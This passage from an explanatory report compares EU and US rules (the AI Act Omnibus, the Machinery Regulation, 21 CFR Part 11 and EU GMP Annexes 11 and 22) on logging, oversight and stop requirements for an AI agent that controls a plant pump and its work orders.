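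The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends as much on the consequences of a wrong speed command as on the vendor's description of the product. A command that slightly lowers the level in a storage tank would endanger nobody, but one that causes a loss of cooling at a power station might.

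A plant can also take on the provider's duties by changing what a system is for. Suppose it buys an agent for work orders and adds a script that slows pumps to prevent accidents. If the change makes the agent high-risk, Article 25 treats the plant as the new provider. The original vendor must then normally supply documentation, describe known failures and give technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The plant should therefore read the vendor's terms before writing the script.

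Booking a technician could also bring the agent under the Act, because Annex III covers managing workers, including systems that allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits. An agent that books whoever is free probably isn't covered, but one that uses past records to choose the fastest technician may well be, in the biscuit factory as much as in the waterworks. The technician would then have a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

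All of this is provisional. The volume of general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft appeared seven weeks before the Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. According to Secure Privacy, a software vendor, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the guidelines even though they are not binding, so a company that classifies a system differently should keep a written justification.

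### Machinery

The Machinery Regulation covers the pump itself, as an assembly of moving parts with a drive. It will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to van der Zwaan (2026), who works for a company that sells software-testing tools. The Omnibus did not change that date. The new rules mostly concern how manufacturers design and build machines, so a pump installed in 2015 doesn't need a new log in 2027.

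The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets two logging requirements for control systems. The first covers data about interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold, and this log must remain available for five years after the upload. The second applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. If software performs a safety function on such a machine, the control system must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year.

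If a technician uploads new safety software on 1 March 2027, the log of that upload must be kept until 1 March 2032. Data about a safety decision that the software makes the same day must be kept only until 1 March 2028. The retention period is less clear for an intervention without an upload, because the five years run from "such upload". The Regulation also doesn't define "intervention". An ordinary speed command is probably normal operation, while raising the controller's maximum permitted speed looks more like an intervention.

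Both logs exist "exclusively" to show an authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the Regulation. A plant that wants to trace a cancelled order, or to know which agent slowed the pump and on whose authority, should keep its own log as well.

Another provision requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not, but sets no retention period for that evidence. If the manufacturer has designed the machine to treat the speed setting as part of its configuration, the evidence could reveal a command that bypassed the agent's log.

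The rules on stopping are firmer than those in the AI Act. Once somebody has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Neither a failed wireless connection nor connecting a remote device may create a hazard. A pump manufacturer who offers a connection for outside software therefore has to consider what a mistaken command could do. It must also be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine so that it stays safe. These duties protect people from the machine and don't require anyone to restore the pump's speed to 100%.

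One provision of the Regulation comes close to requiring a reason for an action. Where relevant, an autonomous, self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why". The explanation comes before the action, when an operator can still object, but the provision doesn't require anyone to save it.

Connecting an agent to an old pump could bring the pump under the new rules if the change is a "substantial modification". This means that the manufacturer did not foresee the change, that it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that it makes new protective measures necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Letting an agent choose speeds between 80% and 100%, within the pump's normal range, would rarely meet all these conditions, but a change could meet them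 if it lets the agent restart the pump while a technician might be working on it.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act, including Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Articles 12 and 14 and the provider's duty to keep logs in Article 19, but they need not reflect Article 26. A plant using such a machine may therefore have no equivalent duty to keep the logs, even though it would often be the only party that has them.

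### Medicines

A US regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to keep. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the information recorded earlier. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself and make it available to the FDA.

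Whether Part 11 applies to the pump order depends on what the pump does. US drug manufacturing rules require a written log of maintenance on major equipment, except routine work such as lubrication. Replacing a bearing on a pump that moves a drug ingredient could belong in that log, and if the plant keeps the log in its maintenance system, Part 11 applies to it. The rules would not require a log entry for repairing a drainage pump in the car park.

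Part 11's audit-trail rule doesn't require a reason for a change. If the planner corrects a cancellation code from "duplicate" to "false reading", the rule requires the system to keep the old code and record the time of the change, but doesn't require her to explain it. Other FDA rules can be stricter, such as those for laboratory safety studies, which require a reason for any change to automated data entries.

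The EU's equivalent, Annex 11 to its guide on good manufacturing practice, is guidance that inspectors use to judge whether a manufacturer complies with the law. Its 2011 version asks companies to consider, based on a risk assessment, keeping an audit trail of all relevant changes and deletions. It also expects them to document the reason for any change or deletion of relevant data and to review audit trails regularly. These provisions would cover the planner's correction if the cancellation code mattered to the quality of the medicine, but not necessarily the original cancellation, which may add a new status without changing earlier data.

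Part 11 refers to "operator" entries, a term that fits a person at a screen better than an agent. A cautious company would log an agent's entries the same way and identify the agent by name. Part 11 is clearer about signatures, because it requires each electronic signature to be unique to one individual.

In July 2025, EU regulators published drafts of a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI. The Annex 22 draft covered models that give the same output for the same input and don't learn in use. It advised against using generative AI, including large language models, in critical applications. Under that wording, an agent could probably still draft a work order for a person to check, but it shouldn't decide alone whether a pump is fit for the next batch.

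### Guidance for plant control systems

Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published voluntary joint guidance in December 2025 on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to keep people overseeing the AI and to cover the AI in their incident response plans. For the pump, such a plan could name who stops the agent and who then checks the pump's speed.

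Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gaps in the AI Act. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is legally presumed to comply.

### The rules compared

| Text and status | Who has the duty | What to log | For how long | Reason required? | Stop required? |
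|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems: binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider and deployer | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | At least 6 months | Not in the log | Yes, where appropriate |
| Machinery Regulation, all control systems: binding from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer | Interventions and safety-software versions | 5 years after upload | No | Nothing may block a stop |
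| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines: binding from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer | Safety-related decisions by software | 1 year | Told to operators, where relevant | Nothing may block a stop |
| 21 CFR Part 11: binding | Companies keeping FDA-required electronic records | Entries that create, change or delete records | As long as the record | No | No |
| EU Annex 11, 2011 version: guidance | Medicine manufacturers | Relevant changes and deletions, depending on risk | No separate period | Yes, for changes and deletions | No |

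None of the provisions in the table requires a plant to release parts, labour or purchases that depended on a cancelled instruction. The machinery rules protect people from injury, and the medicine rules protect the reliability of records. Leaving two bearings reserved for a cancelled order doesn't endanger people or make records less reliable, unless another repair that matters for safety needs them. A medicine plant could keep a perfect audit trail of the pump order, with a documented reason for every change, and still have only 1 bearing available instead of 3 because the other 2 were never released.

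A plant that wants its agents to clean up after a cancellation must therefore require this in its own procedures and in its contracts with software vendors. A contract could specify that cancelling an order ends every reservation linked to it, and that the software reports any it could not end. It could also require both parties to keep the logs until after the next annual stock count, even where the legal minimum is six months.
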